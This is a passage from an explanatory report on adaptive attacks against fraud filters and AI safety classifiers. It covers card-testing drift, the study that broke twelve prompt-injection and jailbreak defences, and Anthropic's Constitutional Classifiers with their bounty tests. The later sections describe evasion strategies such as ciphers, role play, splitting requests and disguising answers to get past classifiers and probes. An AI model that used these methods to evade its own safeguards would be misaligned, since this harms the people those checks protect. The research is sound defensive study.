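The share of correct alerts also depends on how much fraud there is. All the models in the study did best in February 2015, when there were more fraudulent cards than in any other month, and poorly in October 2014, when there were fewest. A bank that used this figure to monitor its filter could mistake a rise in fraud for an improvement in the filter. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also calculate a figure that adjusts for the amount of fraud. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50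 fraudulent ones, only 40% of the alerts were correct, but the system found 80% of the fraudulent cards. The bank can't calculate the second figure that day, because it doesn't yet know that there were 50 fraudulent cards.

To test sudden change, the researchers joined data from months that were far apart. One series in the 2015 paper jumped from October 2013 to September 2014. The share of correct alerts fell from 76% in the first month to 39% in the second for the single model, and from 79% to 59% for the two averaged models. But in a series that jumped from September 2013 to August 2014, both methods did better after the join, so some months were easier than others. The later study used ten such series and measured accuracy by counting cards. The averaged models lost 7.7% of their accuracy on average, and a model trained only on delayed labels lost 12.5%.

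These tests support training separate models, but they don't measure resistance to an adaptive attack. The payments came from old records, so no fraudster could respond to the models being tested. The sudden change also included everything that honest shoppers had started doing differently in the meantime.

### Fraudsters or a software update

In December 2013, the share of correct alerts dropped substantially for both methods. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attributed the drop to Christmas shopping. A successful new type of fraud could have caused a similar drop, but the bank would have had to respond differently.

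The speed of drift is one clue to its cause, since website changes tend to be sudden and fraudsters' changes gradual. Tax and colleagues wanted a detector that would raise an alarm for gradual drift caused by fraudsters but not for changes the firm made to its own website, and in 2021 they listed this as an open problem. They explained that speed alone isn't enough because firms often try out a new payment page on some of their users first (an A/B test), so the firm's own changes can also spread gradually. Detectors that look for unusual payments produce a burst of false alarms after every new release, because the release makes many honest payments look unusual.

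Ignoring sudden changes is also dangerous, because if a criminal discovers a complete bypass and uses it heavily the same day, the resulting change would look like the effect of a software update.

The A/B test is a better clue to the cause than the speed of the rise in missed fraud. If missed fraud rises equally among customers with the old page and those with the new one, the new page probably isn't the cause. A firm also knows when it released each change, including changes to other filters such as the login check. Comparing the two groups still requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, so it can confirm a suspicion weeks later but can't provide an early warning.

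Investigators who notice a new type of fraud can write a rule to block it until the model learns to recognise it. Tax and colleagues warn that such rules can stop working soon after they are introduced.

One advantage of card payments is that card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks. Once it has passed, a day's labels are as complete as they will get. Before that, the count of frauds is too low, but a firm can correct for this if it knows how quickly chargebacks usually arrive. Suppose 40% normally arrive within two weeks. If a firm has received 20 chargebacks for payments made two weeks ago, it should expect about 50 in total. Tax and colleagues knew of no research on detecting drift when label delay has an upper limit.

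### Card testing

Some payment fraud changes quickly. In card testing, criminals buy lists of stolen card details and use software to attempt small payments with each card to find out which ones still work. In a closely related attack, enumeration, criminals guess missing card details, such as the expiry date, by automatically trying different values in online payments. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) ranks enumeration among the top threats to payments.

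These attacks give criminals the kind of feedback that made spam filters vulnerable in Lowd and Meek's experiments. When a payment is approved, the criminal learns that the card works and that the filter let it through. A decline is less informative, since the card may have expired. But card testers make many attempts. Stripe reports in *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report* (2025) that 25% of the testing attacks it blocks involve more than a million attempts against a single business, many times the number that attackers in laboratory studies usually need.

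The best-documented example is a wave of card testing between February and August 2022. Stripe says it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak, and that the fees from such attacks can bankrupt small merchants within hours. It cut the time it took to release an updated model from a day or two to an hour. At the peak rate, about 830,000 attempts arrive in an hour, compared with 20 to 40 million in a day or two. The company also limited how many requests its system would process in a short time. It says it halved the number of attacks that got through, without increasing the share of legitimate payments it mistook for fraud.

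Faster updates only help if there is new labelled data to learn from, and card networks don't label card testing. A cardholder may dispute a small charge, but an attempted payment of zero creates no charge to dispute. Stripe therefore had to develop its own way to label the attempts.

In May 2025, Stripe announced that its earlier models had gradually reduced card testing by 80% over two years. A new model, trained on tens of billions of payments, then increased the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Emily Sands of Stripe, describes a rise from 59% to 97%, which is a relative increase of 64% and so probably the same result. If so, the earlier models were still missing about 41% of these attacks after two years of steady improvement. These figures all come from Stripe and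 depend on its own labels, so an attack that its labelling method doesn't recognise isn't counted as a miss.

More recent figures from Visa also look encouraging. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that the company blocked 13% more unique enumeration attacks over six months. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*, which covers the same report, says that enumeration losses were 16% lower in July to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Better filters would explain this, but so would criminals moving elsewhere, and Visa says that attackers often turn to less-defended targets, frequently people. The enumeration figures don't include victims who are tricked into making a payment themselves.

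*Using AI to Combat Rising Card Testing* (2025), the Merchant Risk Council's summary of a talk by Sony and Stripe, describes recent card-testing attacks as more sophisticated and more distributed. Limiting the number of requests from each source is less effective when the attempts come from many sources.

Banks can avoid some of the label delay when criminals compromise accounts through card testing. Visa (2025) describes a service that identifies these accounts and warns the issuing banks before criminals make money from the accounts. The bank then doesn't have to wait for the cardholder to find a fraudulent purchase.

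### Detectors that watch labelled errors

Once labels arrive, an operator has to decide whether a few more errors than usual are a coincidence. Several statistical methods make this decision automatically, and Korycki and Krawczyk review many of them in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), card fraud researchers mostly diagnose drift only when the error rate goes up.

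One of the oldest and most popular is the Drift Detection Method (DDM) from 2004. After i labelled items, it calculates the share of errors so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest, which is the filter's best performance. It then reacts at two levels:

- a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- an alarm when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

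After a warning, the operator starts saving recent items, and after an alarm, a new model trained on those items replaces the old one.

Only about 0.2% of the card payments in the studies were fraudulent, so a filter that suddenly missed every fraud would raise the error rate for all payments by at most 0.2 percentage points. It is better for the detector to track the share of frauds that the filter missed.

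Suppose a filter has missed 5% of the first 1,000 labelled frauds. The standard deviation of that miss rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. If the filter starts missing 60% of frauds, DDM raises an alarm after about 25 more labelled frauds. With a history of 10,000 labelled frauds, it would need about 79 more, because DDM averages the miss rate over the filter's whole history, and recent errors change the average less when that history is long. A later version, RDDM, discards old items to avoid this delay.

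The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between consecutive errors. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, the average distance between misses falls from about 20 frauds to about 10. Korycki and Krawczyk say this makes EDDM quicker to detect slow changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If their averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals drift and drops the older results. The window grows while the filter is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to choose its length in advance.

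Korycki and Krawczyk warn that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from data an attacker planted to imitate it. Such data could make an operator replace a good model with one trained on the attacker's examples, or delay the response to a real change.

### What 45 days of delay costs

The effect of late labels is easiest to calculate with another detector, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up how far the miss rate has been above a tolerated level:

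S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the miss rate on day t and k is the tolerated level. Days with a miss rate above k increase the sum S, and days with a rate below k reduce it, but never to less than zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the filter normally misses 5% of frauds, and the operator chooses k = 10 and h = 30, in percentage points. If the miss rate jumps to 60%, the sum reaches 50 on the first day and the alarm goes off. If the miss rate instead rises by 1 point a day, starting with 6% on day 1, the sum stays at zero through day 5, when the miss rate reaches 10%. The sum then grows by 1 on day 6, 2 on day 7 and so on, reaching 28 on day 12 and 36 on day 13, when the alarm goes off.

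If every label arrives 45 days late, the detector does the same calculation 45 days later. The table gives the damage in point-days, where one point-day is a miss rate one point above normal for one day.

| | Jump to 60% | Rise of 1 point a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm with immediate labels | day 1 | day 13 |
| Excess misses by then | 55 point-days | 91 point-days |
| Alarm with labels 45 days late | day 46 | day 58 |
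| Excess misses by then | 2,530 point-days | 1,711 point-days |
| True miss rate on the day of the late alarm | 60% | 63% |

For a bank with 1,000 frauds a day, one point-day is 10 extra missed frauds. The jump causes 25,300 extra misses before the late alarm, and the gradual rise causes 17,110. The gradual rise caused more misses when labels were immediate because it took longer to detect, but the jump causes more when labels are late because it does its full damage on every day of the wait.

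Making the detector more sensitive helps very little. Lowering h from 30 to 10 would move the late alarm for the gradual rise from day 58 to day 55, and reduce the point-days before it from 1,711 to 1,540. Getting the labels after 15 days instead of 45 would help much more, because the original detector would then raise its alarm on day 28, after 406 point-days.

A more sensitive detector also produces more false alarms. If 100 frauds a day get labels and the true miss rate is 5%, the measured daily miss rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A higher k reduces false alarms from this variation but lets some real failures go undetected. With k = 10, the miss rate could double from 5% to 10% and stay there without ever triggering an alarm.

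The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real chargebacks don't all arrive on the same day. Suppose a bank has 1,000 frauds a day and a tenth of cardholders notice within a week. If the miss rate jumps from 5% to 60%, the bank misses 600 frauds a day instead of 50. It would then receive about 60 early complaints for each day's payments instead of 5, and wouldn't need to wait until day 46 to know that something was wrong. A gradual rise is harder to spot this way. After a week, the miss rate would be 12%, and early complaints for each day's payments would have risen only from about 5 to 12, some of which might not have reached the bank yet.

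## Twelve published AI defences tested by attackers who adapt

Developers of AI defences usually have to judge them before anyone has seriously attacked them, so they test them on attacks that are already published. Many defences looked very strong in these tests until researchers attacked twelve of them with methods adapted to each.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and the USENIX Security conference accepted their paper for 2026.

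### The defences and the attackers

Some of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that an AI assistant reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. An assistant that obeys them might delete files or send private data to a stranger.

Four of the defences are separate classifiers like the spam and fraud filters. The others change the model's instructions or training, or rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

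| Type | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions point the model to the user's real request or tell it to refuse harmful ones | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | A classifier blocks text that looks like an attack | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, PIGuard 71%, Model Armor 90% |
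| Secret knowledge | A hidden test shows whether a text has changed the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures aren't comparable across defences. They tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper, so the benchmarks, models and attack methods differ. Circuit Breakers' figure is five points higher than MELON's, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is the weaker defence.

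For some defences the attackers could see the inside of the model, while for others they saw only scores or the final output. Nasr and colleagues assumed that computing power was plentiful, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

All the attacks followed the same cycle of trying something, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. In the search attack, one language model wrote new candidates after seeing earlier attempts, and another rated them from 1 to 10. This attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement learning attack changed the attacking model's weights to favour whatever had worked, and the model could read the developers' description of their defence. A third attack, which uses the target model's internals, was used only against RPO.

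Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place. They beat every challenge. (Anthropic also relied on human attackers to test its Constitutional Classifiers.)

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. Much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

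### The same filter under two tests

Three of the four filters are small language models that their developers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks with tools such as a calendar and a chat program. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. These are the results when the assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

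| Filter | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Tasks the assistant completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard is the clearest case. The static attack never succeeded against it, but the search attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios. Nobody had retrained the filter between the two tests, so its strength hadn't changed, though the estimate of that strength fell sharply. The static test had measured how well PIGuard handled one old attack, which was a very poor guide to how it would handle a new one.

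PIGuard's weakness was there from the day its developers released it, whereas spam and card fraud filters became less accurate as the incoming items changed. An operator who trusted the static result would have a wrong figure from the start, but would see no evidence of the error as long as real attackers kept using old templates. Once someone adapted, the detection rate would fall as the new attack spread, as with the spammers' word lists.

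On another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed against all four filters, but it also failed without a filter, so the result wasn't evidence that the filters worked. A developer who ran only the static test, and only with filters in place, would have seen four perfect scores and missed this. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Model Armor reduced its success rate to 56% and PIGuard to 49%.

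On Gemini, the other three filters weren't impressive even against the old template. PromptGuard lowered the template's success rate only from 30% to 26%. The near-zero rates in the original papers came from those papers' own tests, so part of the gap between old and new results reflects a change of benchmark. PIGuard's two figures come from the same benchmark and model, so a change of benchmark doesn't explain its fall.

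PIGuard resisted attacks relatively well, but the assistant completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if an operator reduced the false-positive rate to a practical level. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

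### Many attempts and one success

The search attack's success rates count a scenario as a success if the attack worked at least once in up to 800 queries, whereas detection rates count individual items. A filter can therefore block nearly every harmful item and still fail against almost every attacker who keeps trying.

Suppose each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

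1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 0.1%, the filter stops an average of 999 attempts in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
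| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing p to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real obstacle for a person typing into a web page, but a much smaller one for a program.

In the human contest, most submissions failed against every pairing of model and defence for which Nasr and colleagues give a rate. With PromptGuard protecting GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% succeeded. But if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success.

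The formula also helps explain the results on Gemini. Without a filter, the median successful search took 13 queries, which corresponds to a p of about 5%. With PIGuard, the median was 46, or a p of about 1.5%. By this rough measure, PIGuard stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't help much against an attacker who can make 800 attempts.

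However, if p had been 1.5% in every scenario, 800 attempts would have succeeded practically every time, but the search failed in 29% of scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others. Such variation is one way the assumption of independent attempts with a constant p can fail. For example, if p is 1% for one request in ten and zero for the other nine, the average p is 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker would have succeeded with about 10% of them, compared with 63% if p were 0.1% for every request.

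Repeating the same attempt also breaks the assumption. Many filters always give the same text the same score, so sending a blocked text 1,000 times works no better than sending it once. Slightly rewording it each time may not help much either. In these cases, the formula overstates the attacker's chances.

It understates them when the attacker learns, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this with AI agents instead of filters. In its benchmark, one language model tries to get another to reveal a secret or make a wrong decision. The attacker remembers earlier attempts, but the defender starts afresh each time. The benchmark was run with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests across 21 scenarios.

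| Defender | Attacks that succeed on the first attempt | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

This increase doesn't by itself prove that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't see them won none with the same 15 attempts per contest. Winning 13 of 36 by persistence alone would require about a 3% chance of success per attempt, but the attackers without a memory failed all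 540 attempts. The test was small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

An attacker's progress can be gradual or sudden. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel using reinforcement learning, the defence at first stopped every attempt. Partway through training, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited specific details of the defence. Against other defences, the attacker's score rose more smoothly.

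### How realistic is the attacker's budget?

A critic could object that hardly anyone outside a research laboratory has this much computing power or this much information about a filter, so a filter that experts can break still stops most attackers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers and say they didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

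The search attack didn't need an enormous number of queries, which weakens the objection. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the median successful search against a filter on Gemini took between 21 and 46. Those medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they somewhat understate how many queries the attack needed, but they are still far below the 1,000 that Vassilev and colleagues gave as a typical upper limit.

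The information available to the attacker is a better reason for doubt. The search attack received a confidence score after every attempt, which few operators would show to the public. The score showed which failed attempts had come close. Nasr and colleagues note that with only a yes or no, their search would have been little better than random guessing, so they also gave it the assistant's replies and another model's ratings. The human contestants had less information and still beat every challenge, but there were hundreds of them.

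Operators can also respond during an attack, which a laboratory filter can't. Limiting attempts per account reduces k. Jain and colleagues also found some evidence that a defender can become harder to fool if it remembers earlier attempts. When they let the defending model keep its history, successful attacks fell from 31 to 17 out of 54. A filter that scores each item separately doesn't get this benefit.

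The strongest reply to the objection is that only one person has to search for a bypass. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged, and 67% worked again on the same model. If each attempt were an independent draw with a small p, nearly all of them would have failed. Only 12% worked against a different model, so a bypass is most useful to people attacking the system it was developed for, who can reuse it with almost no effort.

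Assuming that attackers have a large budget is therefore reasonable for a popular service where a single harmful answer matters and attackers can share what they find, but too pessimistic for a small company's assistant that nobody has much reason to attack.

### Detectors from 2026

Some developers now attack their own filters before publishing them. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a detector called LADE in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come first. LADE compares 500 of these probabilities with the patterns that known harmful requests produce. It blocks a request if its pattern is close enough to the five most similar harmful ones.

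In ordinary tests, LADE classified 97% of requests correctly on average, slightly ahead of the best competing filter. Lee and colleagues then ran two attacks on 50 harmful requests. The first only tried to make the language model answer, while the second also tried to get past the filter being tested, with full knowledge of how it worked. The table shows the share of requests each filter detected.

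| Filter | Attack aimed at the model | Attack aimed at the model and the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

LADE and Llama Guard 3 both had perfect scores against the attack aimed at the model, so that test did not distinguish them. Against the adaptive attack, LADE detected 24 requests and Llama Guard 3 detected one.

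Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE is harder to evade because it uses the probabilities of the model under attack. The attacker has to make those probabilities look harmless while still getting a harmful answer from the same model, whereas a separate filter can be fooled independently of the model. This is plausible, but testing one kind of attack on 50 requests provides only weak evidence for it.

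The objection about budgets is stronger here. The attacker knew LADE's threshold and every harmful request in its reference set, and tried 128 candidates in each of 200 rounds, for a total of 25,600 per request. The misses in the table also include requests that a filter passed but the model then refused to answer, so the share of requests that led to real harm could be lower.

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that added examples of successful evasions to LADE's reference set. Detection of one family of automated jailbreaks rose from 42% to 93.5% on examples kept out of the update. The false-positive rate also rose, from 2.2% to 5.4%, which would block about 32,000 more of every million harmless requests.

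Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters stopped at this point, before the spammer could look for new words. Lee and colleagues let the attacker respond to the update. The share of requests that the updated LADE caught then fell from 96% to 48%, which was still twice the 24% that the original version caught against the stronger attack.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, point out that a filter trained on known attacks may not recognise new ones. Their detector instead learns, without training on attacks, which internal features of a language model are usually active when the model gives safe answers. It groups similar answers and flags a new one that doesn't fit the nearest group.

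Not relying on known attacks currently makes the detector much less accurate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, one version caught 36% to 72% of unsafe material, depending on the language model. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. The detector can also mistake unfamiliar text for dangerous text. Another version, with its threshold set to block 5% of familiar safe material, flagged 12% to 92% of harmless text from two sources it hadn't seen before. Adjusting it with a small labelled sample reduced this to about 4% or less.

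The unsafe material in these tests included jailbreaks from eight attack methods, tuned to fool the language model, not the detector. The detection rates are therefore comparable to the middle column of the LADE table, where Llama Guard 3 scored 100%. An attacker who knew about Chen and colleagues' detector would try to make harmful answers resemble safe ones, and these rates don't measure how hard that would be.

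## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then offered rewards to outsiders who could break them. These outsiders had much less success, at least at first, than the participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest, who beat every challenge.

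Anthropic mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, not every harmful answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue that an untrained person trying to make a weapon of mass destruction would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in three would be of limited use to them. The argument doesn't cover an expert who is missing a single step, for whom such a jailbreak might be enough.

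### How the first system works

The process starts with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden categories of content. For chemistry, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids help acquiring restricted ones. The allowed categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones tends to block harmless questions about the same subject.

A language model without safety training writes and answers questions for every category on the list, and another model removes any refusals. The researchers vary these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and add harmless questions from contractors. Because the labels come from the constitution, Anthropic can train against a new danger without waiting for labelled traffic. The training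 data can still cover only the dangers and tricks that a person or model has come up with.

The first system uses two classifiers trained on this data. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

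A stop is final, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted gradually from one to the other during training:

score after token t = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p₁, …, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimate after token t. The weight ω starts at 0 to keep training stable and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through. Suppose the estimates for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been below the threshold.

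Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code between the user and the model. If such a request gets through, the output classifier may not recognise the coded answer, because it receives only the answer and not the request.

### The bounty test

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

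An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five. The best participant passed on six by combining several reports.

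The figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from usage logs. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using participants' self-reported hours, and warn that this may make it too high.

Anthropic later replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts to measure how much protection each part of the system provided. About 14% succeeded against Claude's ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to evade the filters that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details.

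The prototype achieved this strong result while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Lowering the threshold makes any filter harder to get past, so the result is weak evidence that a version customers would tolerate would be as robust.

A programming error made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anyone monitoring the classifier's scores would have seen it working properly while harmful text reached the user.

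### A usable version and the public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused far less. They expanded the list of allowed content, used a smaller model for the classifiers and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Anthropic's 2025 blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

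The new version refused 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. However, it covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with the constitution from the bounty test, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, much lower than 44% but more than four times the 0.38 points that Anthropic publicised.

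Anthropic had prepared all 10,000 prompts beforehand, including the attacks designed to get around classifiers. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it tested the new version adaptively by inviting the public to attack it. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and an automated grader judged the answers. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total.

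Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The borderline jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions, and for one question the participant had to supply parts of the answer. The other two participants used methods that weren't universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and prompt injection. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

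The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service for two reasons. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real service, it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

The usable version fell after fewer hours than the prototype, but the two tests had different questions, rules and participants, so they can't establish that it was weaker. Still, it would be surprising if cutting refusals so sharply hadn't weakened it at all.

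In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3. It said it hadn't yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. In its report on the protections, Anthropic says they substantially increase the time and skill needed to get potentially harmful information, but doesn't claim that no universal jailbreak exists. The company also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets.

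### The second system

Anthropic announced a new design in January 2026. The paper describing it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), was accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper opens by describing two weaknesses of the old design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer made sense only when read with the request.

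These tricks make the model's answers less useful to the attacker, because the model makes more mistakes when working with disguised text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

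Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the instructions for disguising it. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

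Anthropic's solution was a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first version used a small language model for the screening and escalated about 10% of traffic. The final version uses a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers that Claude has already calculated.

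For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The activations are a, the weights are w, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe has the same form as the maximum entropy spam filter, with activations in place of words. Like LADE, it should be harder to evade than a separate filter, because it uses activations that the model also needs for its answer.

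Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so if two exchanges start with the same innocent introduction and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during the introduction. To prevent this, they also gave each token a weight proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged raw score and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Tokens that already look harmless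 then hardly count, and the probe's score can stay low until the harm begins.

When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Because the system would have refused fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges, more than 99% of the probe's alarms can be false without annoying many users.

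The second classifier can't correct the probe's misses, because it only examines exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier blocks 95% of those, the detection rate is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. If attackers found a way to stop the probe from escalating half of the harmful exchanges, the detection rate could be at most 50%, however good the second classifier was.

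### Costs and vulnerabilities compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
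| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
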